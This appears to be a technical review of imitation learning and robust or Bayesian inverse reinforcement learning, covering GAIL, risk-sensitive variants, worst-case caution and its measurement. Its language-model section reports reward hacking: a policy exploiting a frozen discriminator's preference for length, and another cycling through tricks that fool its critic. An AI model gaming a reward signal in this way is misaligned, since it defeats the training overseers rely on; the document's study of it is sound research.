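| Method | Similar degree | Varying degree |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
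| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one training environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. Villin and colleagues gave every state–action pair its own feature, which keeps the learned reward from generalising and so removes its main advantage over a cloned policy. A smaller set of meaningful features might reverse the result.

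In a test with 100 mazes, actively choosing which maze to have demonstrated, from the start, worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes that had no solution. The simulated expert acts at random when no cell it can reach is better than any other, so its behaviour in such a maze shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same.

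Villin and colleagues also bound the loss in environments outside the training set. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect behaviour in any training environment. More demonstrations in the training environments don't reduce this part. For example, if none of the training buildings has a red tile, the weight on red belongs to the second part.

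## Adversarial imitation with neural-network rewards

Most of the methods described so far need a list of features, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A simulated walking robot, for example, can supply hundreds of numbers at every time step, and it is hard to know which combinations of them describe good walking. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the list with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the learner's behavior at each time step from the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward, so the learner earns more for behavior that resembles the expert's.

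### From the worst-case reward to a classifier

Write E_π[f] for the discounted total of f that the learner collects on average, and E_E[f] for the expert's total. The adversary picks the reward r under which the expert leads by the most, and the learner tries to keep that lead small:

min over π of max over r of E_E[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)]

This game is too harsh if r can be any function. The adversary can make the reward arbitrarily large or small wherever the two occupancies differ, so the lead has no upper limit unless they match exactly. With a finite set of recordings, the learner would also have to avoid every state–action pair missing from them, including pairs the real expert visits.

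Ho and Ermon therefore charge the adversary a penalty, ψ(r), which they subtract from the lead. They prove that this game has the same solution as inferring a penalised reward and then planning for it, provided that the policy also gets a bonus for randomness. The older algorithms fit the same scheme, with a penalty of zero for rewards inside the norm ball or the known-sign set and infinity for rewards outside it. GAIL allows any positive reward and uses the penalty

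ψ(r) = E_E[r − log(1 − e^(−r))]

This penalty is smallest when the expert's steps earn log 2, about 0.69, and it grows without limit as their reward approaches zero. Subtracting it from the lead cancels E_E[r], which leaves

E_E[log(1 − e^(−r))] − E_π[r]

Now let D = e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log D, and the game becomes

min over π of max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

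The terms with D are the usual score for a classifier, where D is the estimated probability that a step came from the learner. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ sets the size of the randomness bonus. (Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are these rewards with the sign reversed. Many later papers let D be the probability that a step came from the expert.)

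For a fixed policy, the best possible D at each state–action pair is the learner's occupancy divided by the sum of the learner's and expert's occupancies. The score then equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are identical.

### One training round

Suppose the expert in the original building always takes the detour, and the learner currently takes each route on half its runs. A training round goes like this:

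1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly to improve its score. A fully trained discriminator would output 1 for moves on the straight route, which only the learner makes, and 1/3 for moves on the detour, which the expert makes twice as often as the learner.
3. Compute the reward −log D for each recorded step. With the fully trained discriminator, this is 0 for moves on the straight route and 1.10 for moves on the detour.
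4. Change the policy slightly so that it collects more of this reward. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The learner now takes the detour more often, and the next round begins. Once the learner always takes the detour, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 on every move, and every move earns 0.69. The final reward therefore contains no information about how bad gravel is, so it would be useless for planning in another building.

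Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and two other methods on nine simulated control tasks. The other two methods trained neural-network policies against the linear reward sets of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. These linear-reward methods did well on three classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On the humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a robot arm.

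GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it took about as many steps in the environment as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

### What remains of the safety claim

The learner is protected only against rewards that the discriminator can represent. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, closing the gap to the expert over a class of rewards controls performance on the tasks that class represents. A neural network can represent far more rewards than a short feature list can, but it still can't penalise a difference that is missing from its inputs. For example, if the robot's sensors don't register colour, the discriminator can't penalise red tiles for being red.

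A larger class also removes any chance of beating the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, assume that the class contains the opposite of every reward in it. The game value is then 0, as it is for MWAL when the designer adds a negated copy of every feature. GAIL's restriction to positive rewards doesn't change this when all runs have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the learner's and the expert's totals equally. A GAIL learner would therefore be trained to copy the wasteful expert's extra trips onto the gravel.

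Even matching the expert requires enough demonstrations and a solution to the game between the learner and the discriminator. With few demonstrations, a large discriminator can memorise them and classify all other behaviour as the learner's, including behaviour that the expert would have shown in further demonstrations. GAIL alternates small updates to the two neural networks, with no proof that they converge to a solution.

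Swamy and colleagues work out how much an imperfect solution can cost. Let a task last T steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and let ε be the error in the game, measured per step. They compare methods by what the learner tries to match:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Largest loss against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on its own runs (GAIL) | Practice in the environment | 2εT |
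| Action values, on recorded expert steps (cloning) | Recordings only | 2εT² |
| Action values, on its own runs (DAgger) | Practice and an expert who answers questions | εHT |

An action value is the total reward that follows an action. H is a limit on how much reward a single mistake can lose if the expert then takes over, so it is small when mistakes are easy to undo.

Their cliff example shows where the extra factor of T comes from. One wrong action at the first step sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses 1 at every step until the end. Suppose each run has T = 100 steps and the average error per step must stay at ε = 0.001. If the learner practises, each fall gives the discriminator 100 bad steps to penalise, so the learner can fall on only 0.1% of its runs and loses 0.1 per run on average. Offline, the comparison covers only states that the expert visited, so each fall counts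 as one wrong action among 100 steps. The learner can then fall on 10% of its runs with the same average error, and it loses 10 per run on average.

The better bound requires solving a harder optimisation problem. If the learner has four actions at each of 20 steps and every sequence leads somewhere different, it has to search about 10¹² sequences to match rewards, but only 80 separate choices to match action values. Swamy and colleagues also prove that in some tasks with irreversible mistakes, wrong actions must become rarer in proportion to the task's length to keep ε fixed.

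Cloning can still be a good choice. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, who analysed whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert never randomises and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, the error of ordinary cloning shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that practice in the environment is not always necessary. Swamy and colleagues' experiments support this. With enough data, cloning recovered the optimal policy on both of their simulated robots, although their reward-matching method, AdRIL, needed far fewer demonstrations on one of them.

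### Risk-averse variants

GAIL compares averages, and a learner with a good average can still fail badly on some runs. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL policies had more very bad runs than the expert on several tasks. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a penalty to GAIL's objective for the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. The discriminator supplies the costs during training. Under the true reward, the average return over the worst 10% of runs was:

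| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL beat GAIL on all five tasks and the expert on three. But each figure averages about five of 50 runs, so a single fall can change it a lot.

*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) used the same GAIL code but did not find such poor tails. It adds that these simulators are deterministic, so runs differ only because of the policy's own randomness. It also reports an error in one of RAIL's published gradients and corrects it for the comparison.

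They agree, and prove, that GAIL can miss tail risk. If the learner's occupancies differ from the expert's by δ, the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs can differ by at least δ/α, so for the worst 10% the gap can be ten times as large. Occupancies record how often each step happens but not which steps happen together in one run. For example, the two-round MWAL robot and its converted version have the same occupancies, but only the first waits forever on half its runs.

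Their risk-sensitive GAIL looks for the policy with the lowest average cost whose tail is no worse than the expert's. RAIL instead compares the learner's tail with the expert's average, so it ignores how risky the expert is. To make the tests meaningful, Lacotte and colleagues added noise to the actions in two tasks and to the costs in the other two. They gave every method 100 demonstrations and measured the average return over the worst 30% of runs, with 95% confidence intervals over ten random seeds:

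| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL has the best tail result in every row, but its interval overlaps RAIL's everywhere except on CartPole, and it never matches the expert. The differences look clearer when Lacotte and colleagues keep only the ten best of the last 100 policies. However, they select those policies using the true costs, which a designer who needs imitation learning doesn't have.

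Both variants address risk from chance events but not uncertainty about the reward. They compute the tail over runs, using the single reward that the discriminator currently supplies. If a robot follows a fixed route in a building without chance events, all its runs are the same and the CVaR penalty adds no information, even if the designer doesn't know whether the red tile on that route is harmless or terrible. Matching the expert's risk profile doesn't address this uncertainty either, and if the expert took large risks, the learner may take equally large ones.

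### Stability and theory in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made more progress on training and sample sizes than on the safety claim. A 2025 survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, still lists unstable learning as a weakness of adversarial methods and notes that GAIL cannot handle demonstrations that mix several strategies. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) adds that adversarial methods depend heavily on the quality and coverage of the demonstrations.

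Most attempts to stabilise training have focused on the discriminator, but *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. GAIL gives a reward of 1.10 where the expert goes twice as often as the learner, and still gives 0.41 where the expert goes half as often. A related method, AIRL, uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. This gives 0.69 and −0.69 in the same cases, so it penalises the learner for going somewhere more often than the expert does. Both formulas have the same ideal solution but give the learner different signals during training. The paper used a search guided by a language model to find a formula that makes training more stable. Other methods add a second training signal to the discriminator's reward. *FM-IRL* (2025) adds a regularisation module, and *Adversarial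 Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) adds a term that compares actions directly.

Theorists have studied how many demonstrations and practice runs the learner needs to get within ε of the expert. For general function classes, earlier guarantees required a number of each proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. When there is little randomness, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lowers both requirements to the order of 1/ε, even for experts who randomise. Ignoring other factors, an ε of 0.01 would then require 100 of each instead of 10,000.

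However, this result applies to a modified game, which penalises the adversary for large rewards and the learner for deviating from a reference policy. The fast rate holds when the sizes of these penalties are fixed. A learner can solve the modified game exactly and still do worse than the expert under the true reward, by as much as the penalties allow. The result explains why regularised methods learn quickly, but it doesn't provide a tighter safety guarantee.

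### Language models

Developers usually train language models on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead uses an adversarial game for tasks where no program can check the answers. Its method, RARO, trains one model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons and then answers a question. As the critic, it compares this answer with the expert's and either chooses which one is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

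| Task and model size | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

GPT-5 judged the poems. The arithmetic and mathematics results are stronger evidence because Cai and colleagues could verify those answers with a checker that RARO never used.

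The adversarial game needed several additions to work. A critic that saw one answer at a time fell to chance accuracy as the policy improved, for the same reason that GAIL's discriminator ends at 1/2, and its rewards became noise. The policy also learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, which lost its ability to detect old tricks as it learned to detect new ones. Cai and colleagues therefore draw half of the critic's training examples from a store of past answers. Without that store, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. Rewards still oscillated on the poetry task. Cai and colleagues also could not extract a stable set of standards from the critic, which may favor very different answers at different points in training. A designer therefore can't easily tell which rewards the policy has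 been protected against.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) returns to a short list of features to make the reward readable. The discriminator receives only eight numbers about each response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its length and the proportions of various topics. It is a logistic model of these numbers, their squares and their products, so anyone can inspect its weights. But as with any feature list, the reward can't penalise what the list leaves out.

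The readable weights showed that when Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then froze it, it gave longer responses a higher score. The policy exploited this, and its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (short pieces of text), while the demonstrations averaged 532. The frozen discriminator eventually rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own. When the discriminator was regularly retrained, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the responses of the policy trained this way to the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons. The figure was 58.1% with the frozen discriminator and 79.0% with supervised fine-tuning alone. Swamy and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in simulated robots with SQIL, which also never updates its reward.

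After Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the list, retraining made little difference. The frozen version scored 83.7% and the retrained version 84.6%. The method also did worse with another model family, Gemma, where just maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores achieved 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for the method. The demonstrations in all these tests came from larger language models rather than people.

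## Recognising and measuring excess caution

Worst-case methods protect a robot against every reward in the set, including those that the evidence makes implausible. Excess caution is the return a policy gives up to guard against these implausible rewards. It is hard to recognise from behaviour alone, because a robot avoiding a harmless area looks the same as one avoiding a dangerous area.

Suppose a robot's direct route crosses one cell of a kind that the expert never encountered. The designer limits the cell's reward to between −1 and 1, each extra step reduces the total reward by 0.1, and there is no discounting. The maxmin policy treats the cell's reward as −1, so it takes a detour of up to 10 extra steps to avoid the cell. A policy that uses the average value of 0 takes no detour. Both choices follow from the designer's limits, and the demonstrations support neither. If the lower limit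 were −5, the maxmin policy would take a detour of up to 50 extra steps.

Whether a detour is right depends on how likely the cell is to be harmful. A three-step detour reduces the total reward by 0.3, so it is better on average if the cell's expected value is below −0.3. If the cell's value is either −1 or 0, the detour is better when the chance of harm exceeds 30%. If the value is either −1 or 1, that chance must exceed 65%.

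Minimax regret is less cautious here. Crossing loses at most 0.7 compared with the best choice, while the detour can lose 1.3, because the cell might have been worth 1. A robot that minimises its largest regret therefore crosses, or crosses 65% of the time if it may randomise. If the designer knows that the cell can't be a bonus and lowers the upper limit to 0, that share falls to 30%, while the maxmin policy stays the same.

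### Four causes of caution

In the example, the caution comes from a feature that never appeared in the demonstrations. It can be recognised by a weight exactly at the designer's limit, together with a policy that changes when that limit changes.

Caution can also come from rewards that contradict the demonstrations. The norm ball and the known-sign set are the same whatever the expert did, and a large ε allows rewards under which the expert performs badly. One test is to take a policy that maximises its own worst-case return and recompute it with demonstrations from an expert who behaves quite differently. If the policy stays the same, the demonstrations may be doing little to restrict the adversary. Adversaries that choose a separate reward for each state or step cause a similar problem, because these choices can combine into a reward outside the set.

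When the learner does not know whether each feature is good or bad, it mimics the expert, because matching the expert's feature totals is the only way to secure the game value of zero. It matches them even where the expert plainly did badly. A learner that instead maximises its own return stays put if doing so collects no features, because any nonzero total can count against it.

The remaining cause is an arbitrary offset, an amount that a reward adds to the return of every policy. If the adversary can subtract up to 2 from the return under any reward, the guarantee falls by 2 and looks alarming, but the policy stays the same. If the adversary can subtract more under some rewards than others, the policy can change too, as it did in the two-route example. Switching to the margin over the expert or to regret removes the problem.

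### Shaping terms and the adversary's search

Potential shaping often produces such offsets, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the average of the potential Φ over the starting states. Standard reward sets therefore contain families of rewards that rank all policies identically. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) keeps one reward from each family and lets the adversary choose only among these.

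They prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, provided that Φ is zero at the start, so that shaping adds nothing to the return. The condition is important, and the paper's own two-action illustration doesn't meet it. There, the reward for each action can be anything from 0 to 1, and only the difference between the two affects how policies rank. The maxmin policy depends on the representative:

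| Rewards the adversary may use | Maxmin policy |
|---|---|
| The original set | Any policy, since both actions could earn 0 |
| Second action always earns 0, first earns −1 to 1 | Always the second action |
| The two rewards always add up to 0 | A fair coin flip |

All three sets contain the same possible preferences between the actions. A designer who removes shaping without fixing the return at the start can therefore accidentally change the robot's behaviour.

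When the condition holds, the ideal maxmin policy is exactly as cautious as before, but the adversary finds bad rewards more easily. With noisy estimates, an adversary that improves its reward step by step drifts along shaping directions, which wastes its updates. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a goal worth 1, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a reward set containing all rewards within Euclidean distance 5 of the original. The standard adversary continued to use a significant share of its updates on shaping, while the restricted one used almost none. The policy trained against the restricted adversary converged to a substantially higher worst-case return, though Liu and colleagues plot these returns without stating their values.

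That test puts the standard method at an avoidable disadvantage, because the formula of Gadot and colleagues gives the worst-case return for this kind of set directly, without a search. The restriction should be more useful for sets without such a formula.

Liu and colleagues also trained neural-network policies on eight larger tasks. Average return rose by 17.6% with one type of reward set and by 39.0% with another. They describe these gains as evidence of better worst-case returns, but they measured return under the original reward. In a separate test that comes closer to measuring robustness, they added random bonuses during training that could reward moving backwards, then scored the policies on the original reward. On the one-legged robot Hopper, with the first type of reward set, return rose from 1,187 to 2,288 when they removed shaping. Adding a random shaping term instead gave 1,252,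 so changing the reward arbitrarily does not explain the gain.

### Checking a finished policy

The most direct check is to extract the worst reward and ask whether the demonstrations make it credible. If the designer computed the policy with a linear programme, the solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, and the constraints with positive multipliers identify the rewards the adversary uses. For other methods, the designer can fix the policy and search for the reward that gives it the lowest score.

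This search fails for a robot that does nothing, because doing nothing earns 0 under every reward. In the building with the red tile, the robot that learned from the detour stayed at the start, so the designer has to examine the routes it rejected. The route over gravel does worst when gravel has a weight of −1. The demonstrations fit that reward perfectly, because the expert's detour was optimal under it. The route over red does worst when red has a weight of −1, and the demonstrations contain no information about that weight. Neither reward contradicts the evidence, so the designer needs more evidence or a good reason for narrower limits.

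The result is different if the designer also lets the dock's weight vary. The adversary then makes the dock worth −1. Under that reward, the expert walked four steps and incurred a discounted penalty of 0.656, which it could have avoided by staying at the start. If the noisy-designer model from inverse reward design is applied to an expert with β = 10, staying would be about 700 times as likely as the path it took, so the designer should exclude this reward.

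Varying ε helps to separate these two situations. The table shows the return that the robot can guarantee in the building with the red tile, when the dock is worth 1 and both hazard weights lie between −1 and 1:

| ε | Expert went straight over the gravel | Expert took the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With the straight-going expert, the robot crosses the gravel when ε is below 0.656 and stays at the start when ε is above that. At 0.7, it doesn't move because ε is too large. With the detouring expert, it stays at the start even when ε is 0, so the designer can't get it to move by assuming a more competent expert. The designer also doesn't need a precise ε in the first column, because the robot behaves the same way at 0.1 and 0.5.

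A plot of average return against worst-case return shows what the caution costs. Suppose the robot can cross two unseen cells of the same kind, cross one, or avoid both:

| Route | Extra steps | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unseen cells | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| One unseen cell | 1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| No unseen cells | 9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The maxmin policy takes the long route. Compared with crossing one cell, this lowers the average return by 0.8 and improves the worst case by 0.2. Crossing two cells instead of one raises the average return by only 0.1 and lowers the worst case by 0.9. Many designers would choose to cross one cell, although that route maximises neither the average return nor the worst case.

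In larger problems, the designer can trace this curve by maximising a weighted sum of the average return and the worst-case return for different weights. Each point takes one linear programme if the reward set has few corners. The average requires a distribution over rewards. If the designer has no better one and uses a uniform distribution over the set, the curve still depends on the set's limits.

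### Better policies with the same guarantee

Several policies can share the best worst-case return while one of them does better under other rewards, so some caution can be removed without lowering that return. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well under every reward and better under at least one. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, pointed out that standard robust optimisation can return solutions that are not Pareto optimal. They gave methods for checking a solution and finding a better one, which only require solving problems of the same complexity as the original. In their experiments on investment portfolios, stock control and project management, the improved solutions had significant potential gains.

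Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the corresponding result for policies. With finitely many possible models, no policy can beat a maxmin policy under every model, but another policy may beat it under some and tie under the rest. In one example with two possible models, a maxmin policy earns 1 under each, while another policy earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Both guarantee 1, so an algorithm that optimises only the worst case may return either.

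At least one maxmin policy is always Pareto optimal, and finding it takes two steps:

1. Solve the maxmin problem and record its value, z*.
2. Among the policies that earn at least z* under every listed reward, choose the one with the highest total return over all of those rewards.

No policy dominates the result, because such a policy would also meet the constraints and have a higher total, which contradicts step 2. When only the reward is uncertain, both steps are linear programmes over occupancies. If the reward set has corners, listing them is enough, because returns are linear in the weights.

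This would help with the ties that Syed and colleagues blamed for LPAL's poor results. With the wasteful expert, step 2 rules out copying the expert because the straight route has the same worst-case margin and a higher total.

With equal weights on the three features, however, it makes the robot wait two steps before setting off on the straight route, because discounting then makes the gravel count for less. The robot's lead on the dock falls from 0.154 to 0 and its lead on gravel avoidance rises from 0.729 to 0.9, so the total is slightly higher. Doubling the dock's weight removes the delay. Grand-Clément's argument holds for any positive weights, so the designer can choose weights that reflect what is most likely to matter.

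*Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the idea to two-stage decisions, where some choices can wait until more is known. The extended method significantly improved results outside the worst case in a test on where to build facilities. These methods do not remove caution that the guarantee itself requires. For the single unseen cell with a three-step detour, the detour is the only maxmin policy, so there is no tie to break.

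### How much the feedback can settle

A designer also needs to know whether a poor guarantee comes from the policy or from the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli provide a way to measure this. They describe a reward-learning problem by its feedback and its intended use. Each piece of feedback restricts the possible rewards, and the feasible set R contains the rewards that satisfy every restriction. The use consists of the possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if the true reward is r. They define the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use as

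min over x of max over r in R of L(r, x)

The minimax loss is the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can guarantee. If a policy's worst-case loss is well above the minimax loss, a better algorithm could improve the guarantee. If the two losses are equal and still too large, only more feedback or stronger assumptions can reduce them.

Uninformativeness depends on how the feedback is used as well as on the feedback itself. If the loss is regret and the robot faces the unseen cell with a three-step detour available, the uninformativeness is 0.455 when the robot may randomise and 0.7 when it may not. In a building without such a cell, the same demonstrations could have an uninformativeness of 0. Mistakes in the feasible set also affect the measure. If the designer overestimates the expert and excludes the true reward, the uninformativeness may be misleadingly small.

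The Rob-ReL algorithm computes uninformativeness for one use, estimating the difference in return between two given policies. It can combine demonstrations from experts with a known maximum loss, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies. It finds the smallest and largest differences, m and M, that the feasible set allows. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the distance between m and M, (M − m)/2.

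In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL used six randomly generated pieces of feedback to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference the feedback allows | −0.62 |
| Largest difference the feedback allows | 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's estimate | 0.20 |
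| True difference | 0.39 |
| Largest possible error of the estimate | 0.82 |
| Largest possible error with an arbitrary feasible reward | 1.64 |

The actual error was 0.19, much smaller than the worst case. But the range from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. A designer who looked only at the estimate of 0.20 would miss this.

The experiment illustrates the method on a small problem, using exact policies and transition probabilities. For finite data, Lazzati and Metelli prove that with enough samples, the loss exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen error. The proof requires some reward that satisfies every restriction by a margin, and the number of samples grows as that margin shrinks. A demonstration from an expert with a maximum loss of exactly zero leaves no margin, so the theorem doesn't cover it unless the designer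 allows for a small loss.

### Collecting the evidence that matters

More demonstrations reduce caution only if they reveal something about the rewards the adversary relies on. Suppose the designer asks the expert for one demonstration where avoiding the unseen kind of cell takes three extra steps. If a perfect expert crosses the cell, the cell's value must be at least −0.3, and the maxmin policy will no longer take detours of more than three steps to avoid it. If the expert goes around it, the value is at most −0.3, so a detour of up to three steps is justified.

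The most useful demonstration therefore involves the same trade-off the robot will face in deployment. If the robot will have to decide whether to take a six-step detour, an expert's choice about a detour of that length determines what it should do, even though the cell's exact value remains unknown.

A maxmin planner may not ask for this evidence, because the answer has no value under the maxmin criterion. The planner can already guarantee −0.3 by taking the three-step detour, and asking doesn't raise that guarantee because the cell might turn out to be worth −1. Under minimax regret, the answer is valuable because learning the cell's exact value reduces the largest regret from 0.455 to 0. For a planner that considers all values from −1 to 1 equally likely, the answer raises expected reward by 0.12. This is one reason to choose questions by regret, as Regan and Boutilier did, even if the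 final policy is maxmin.

The active method of Villin and colleagues estimates how informative an environment would be from how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward. Going through the environments in turn wastes demonstrations when few environments are informative. For example, if only one building in 100 has a red tile, the expert gives only 1% of the demonstrations there.

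This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm begins by taking the environments in turn. The theoretical length of this phase depends on the unknown reward, and Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstration budget. If the designer can't keep going back to the expert, the algorithm can select all the environments in advance by starting from a reward of zero everywhere. When Villin and colleagues tested ten environments that revealed the same information, choosing among them gave no advantage. A designer should therefore first check that the available environments differ in the features that make the robot cautious.

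### When a mistake cannot be undone

Caution about an unseen cell is much easier to justify if crossing it could end the robot's work. Suppose the robot makes 200 deliveries, each worth 1, and each time must either cross the cell or take the three-step detour. The cell is either harmless or harmful, and after the robot's first crossing, somebody tells it which.

If a harmful cell carries a penalty of 1 and the robot can then switch to the detour, trying the cell once lowers the total reward by at most 0.7 compared with always taking the detour. If the cell is harmless, the robot gains 60 over the 200 deliveries. On average, trying the cell is worthwhile unless the chance of harm is above about 99%.

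If a harmful cell destroys the robot before its first delivery, the robot loses the 140 it would have earned by always taking the detour. The possible saving is still 60, so crossing is now worthwhile on average only if the chance of harm is below 30%, and many owners would refuse a 29% chance of losing the robot. Without an estimate of the chance of harm, nobody can calculate this average. Lazzati and Metelli give this as their reason for planning against the worst case, since they know which rewards are possible but have no distribution over them.

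This defence works only if the reward set includes the irreversible loss. With a lower limit of −1, the maxmin robot from the first example takes nine extra steps to avoid a cell that may be a doormat. It also drives into an unfamiliar stairwell if the way round takes 11 steps, because its reward set includes no loss greater than 1.

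## Replacing the adversary with a probability distribution over rewards

A designer who knows how likely an unfamiliar cell is to be harmful can work out whether the agent should cross it. Worst-case methods do not use such probabilities. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which gives each reward a probability before any demonstrations, and update it on what the expert does. The resulting posterior can still contain the rewards an adversary would pick, but it gives little weight to those that explain the demonstrations badly. The designer then has to decide how much to count the rewards under which a policy would do badly.

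### From demonstrations to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert tries to maximise its return but sometimes makes mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The expert then chooses a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)), summing over every available action b

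This is the softmax or Boltzmann model. The confidence parameter β sets how reliable the expert is, from acting at random at β = 0 to almost always taking the best action when β is large. Multiplying the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions gives the likelihood of a reward, and multiplying that by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

Suppose the expert takes the detour in the original building, β is 10, and the designer thinks gravel's weight is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0. The dock is worth 1, as before.

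| Expert's move | Probability if gravel is −0.5 | Probability if gravel is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Up from the start | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Right from D | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Right from E | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Down from F | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All four | 0.53 | 0.034 |

The demonstration is about 15.6 times as likely if gravel is bad, so the posterior probability of −0.5 is 94%. The first three moves are all evidence, because the expert could have turned back towards the gravel at D or E. The last move is equally likely under both rewards, so it does not change the posterior. Inverse reward design gave 84% in the same building because its only evidence was the designer's single choice of proxy.

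The answer depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the same demonstration gives 60%, and at β = 30 it gives 99.8%. If the expert took the detour out of habit, a high β makes that habit look like near-proof that gravel is harmful. Only the product of β and the size of the rewards matters, so β, like ε, means nothing until the designer fixes the scale of the rewards. Brown and colleagues scale every list of weights to length 1 and set β to 10.

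The prior matters most where the expert provides no evidence, as with the red tiles. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer who knows nothing about the rewards, a prior concentrated near zero if most states are unimportant, and one with peaks at both ends if a few states are goals and the rest carry a penalty. For adventure games they use a prior that links the rewards of similar states. A prior over an unseen feature is no better supported than the limits in a worst-case method, and the designer must also say how likely each value is.

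### Drawing samples

When the weights can take any value, there is rarely a formula for the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from it instead:

1. Start with any reward.
2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. Divide the posterior density of the new reward by that of the old one.
4. Move to the new reward if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and if the move fails, count the old reward again.

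In the gravel example, a chain that proposes the other weight at every step always moves from 0 to −0.5 but moves back only 6% of the time. In the long run it spends 94% of its steps at −0.5, which matches that weight's posterior probability.

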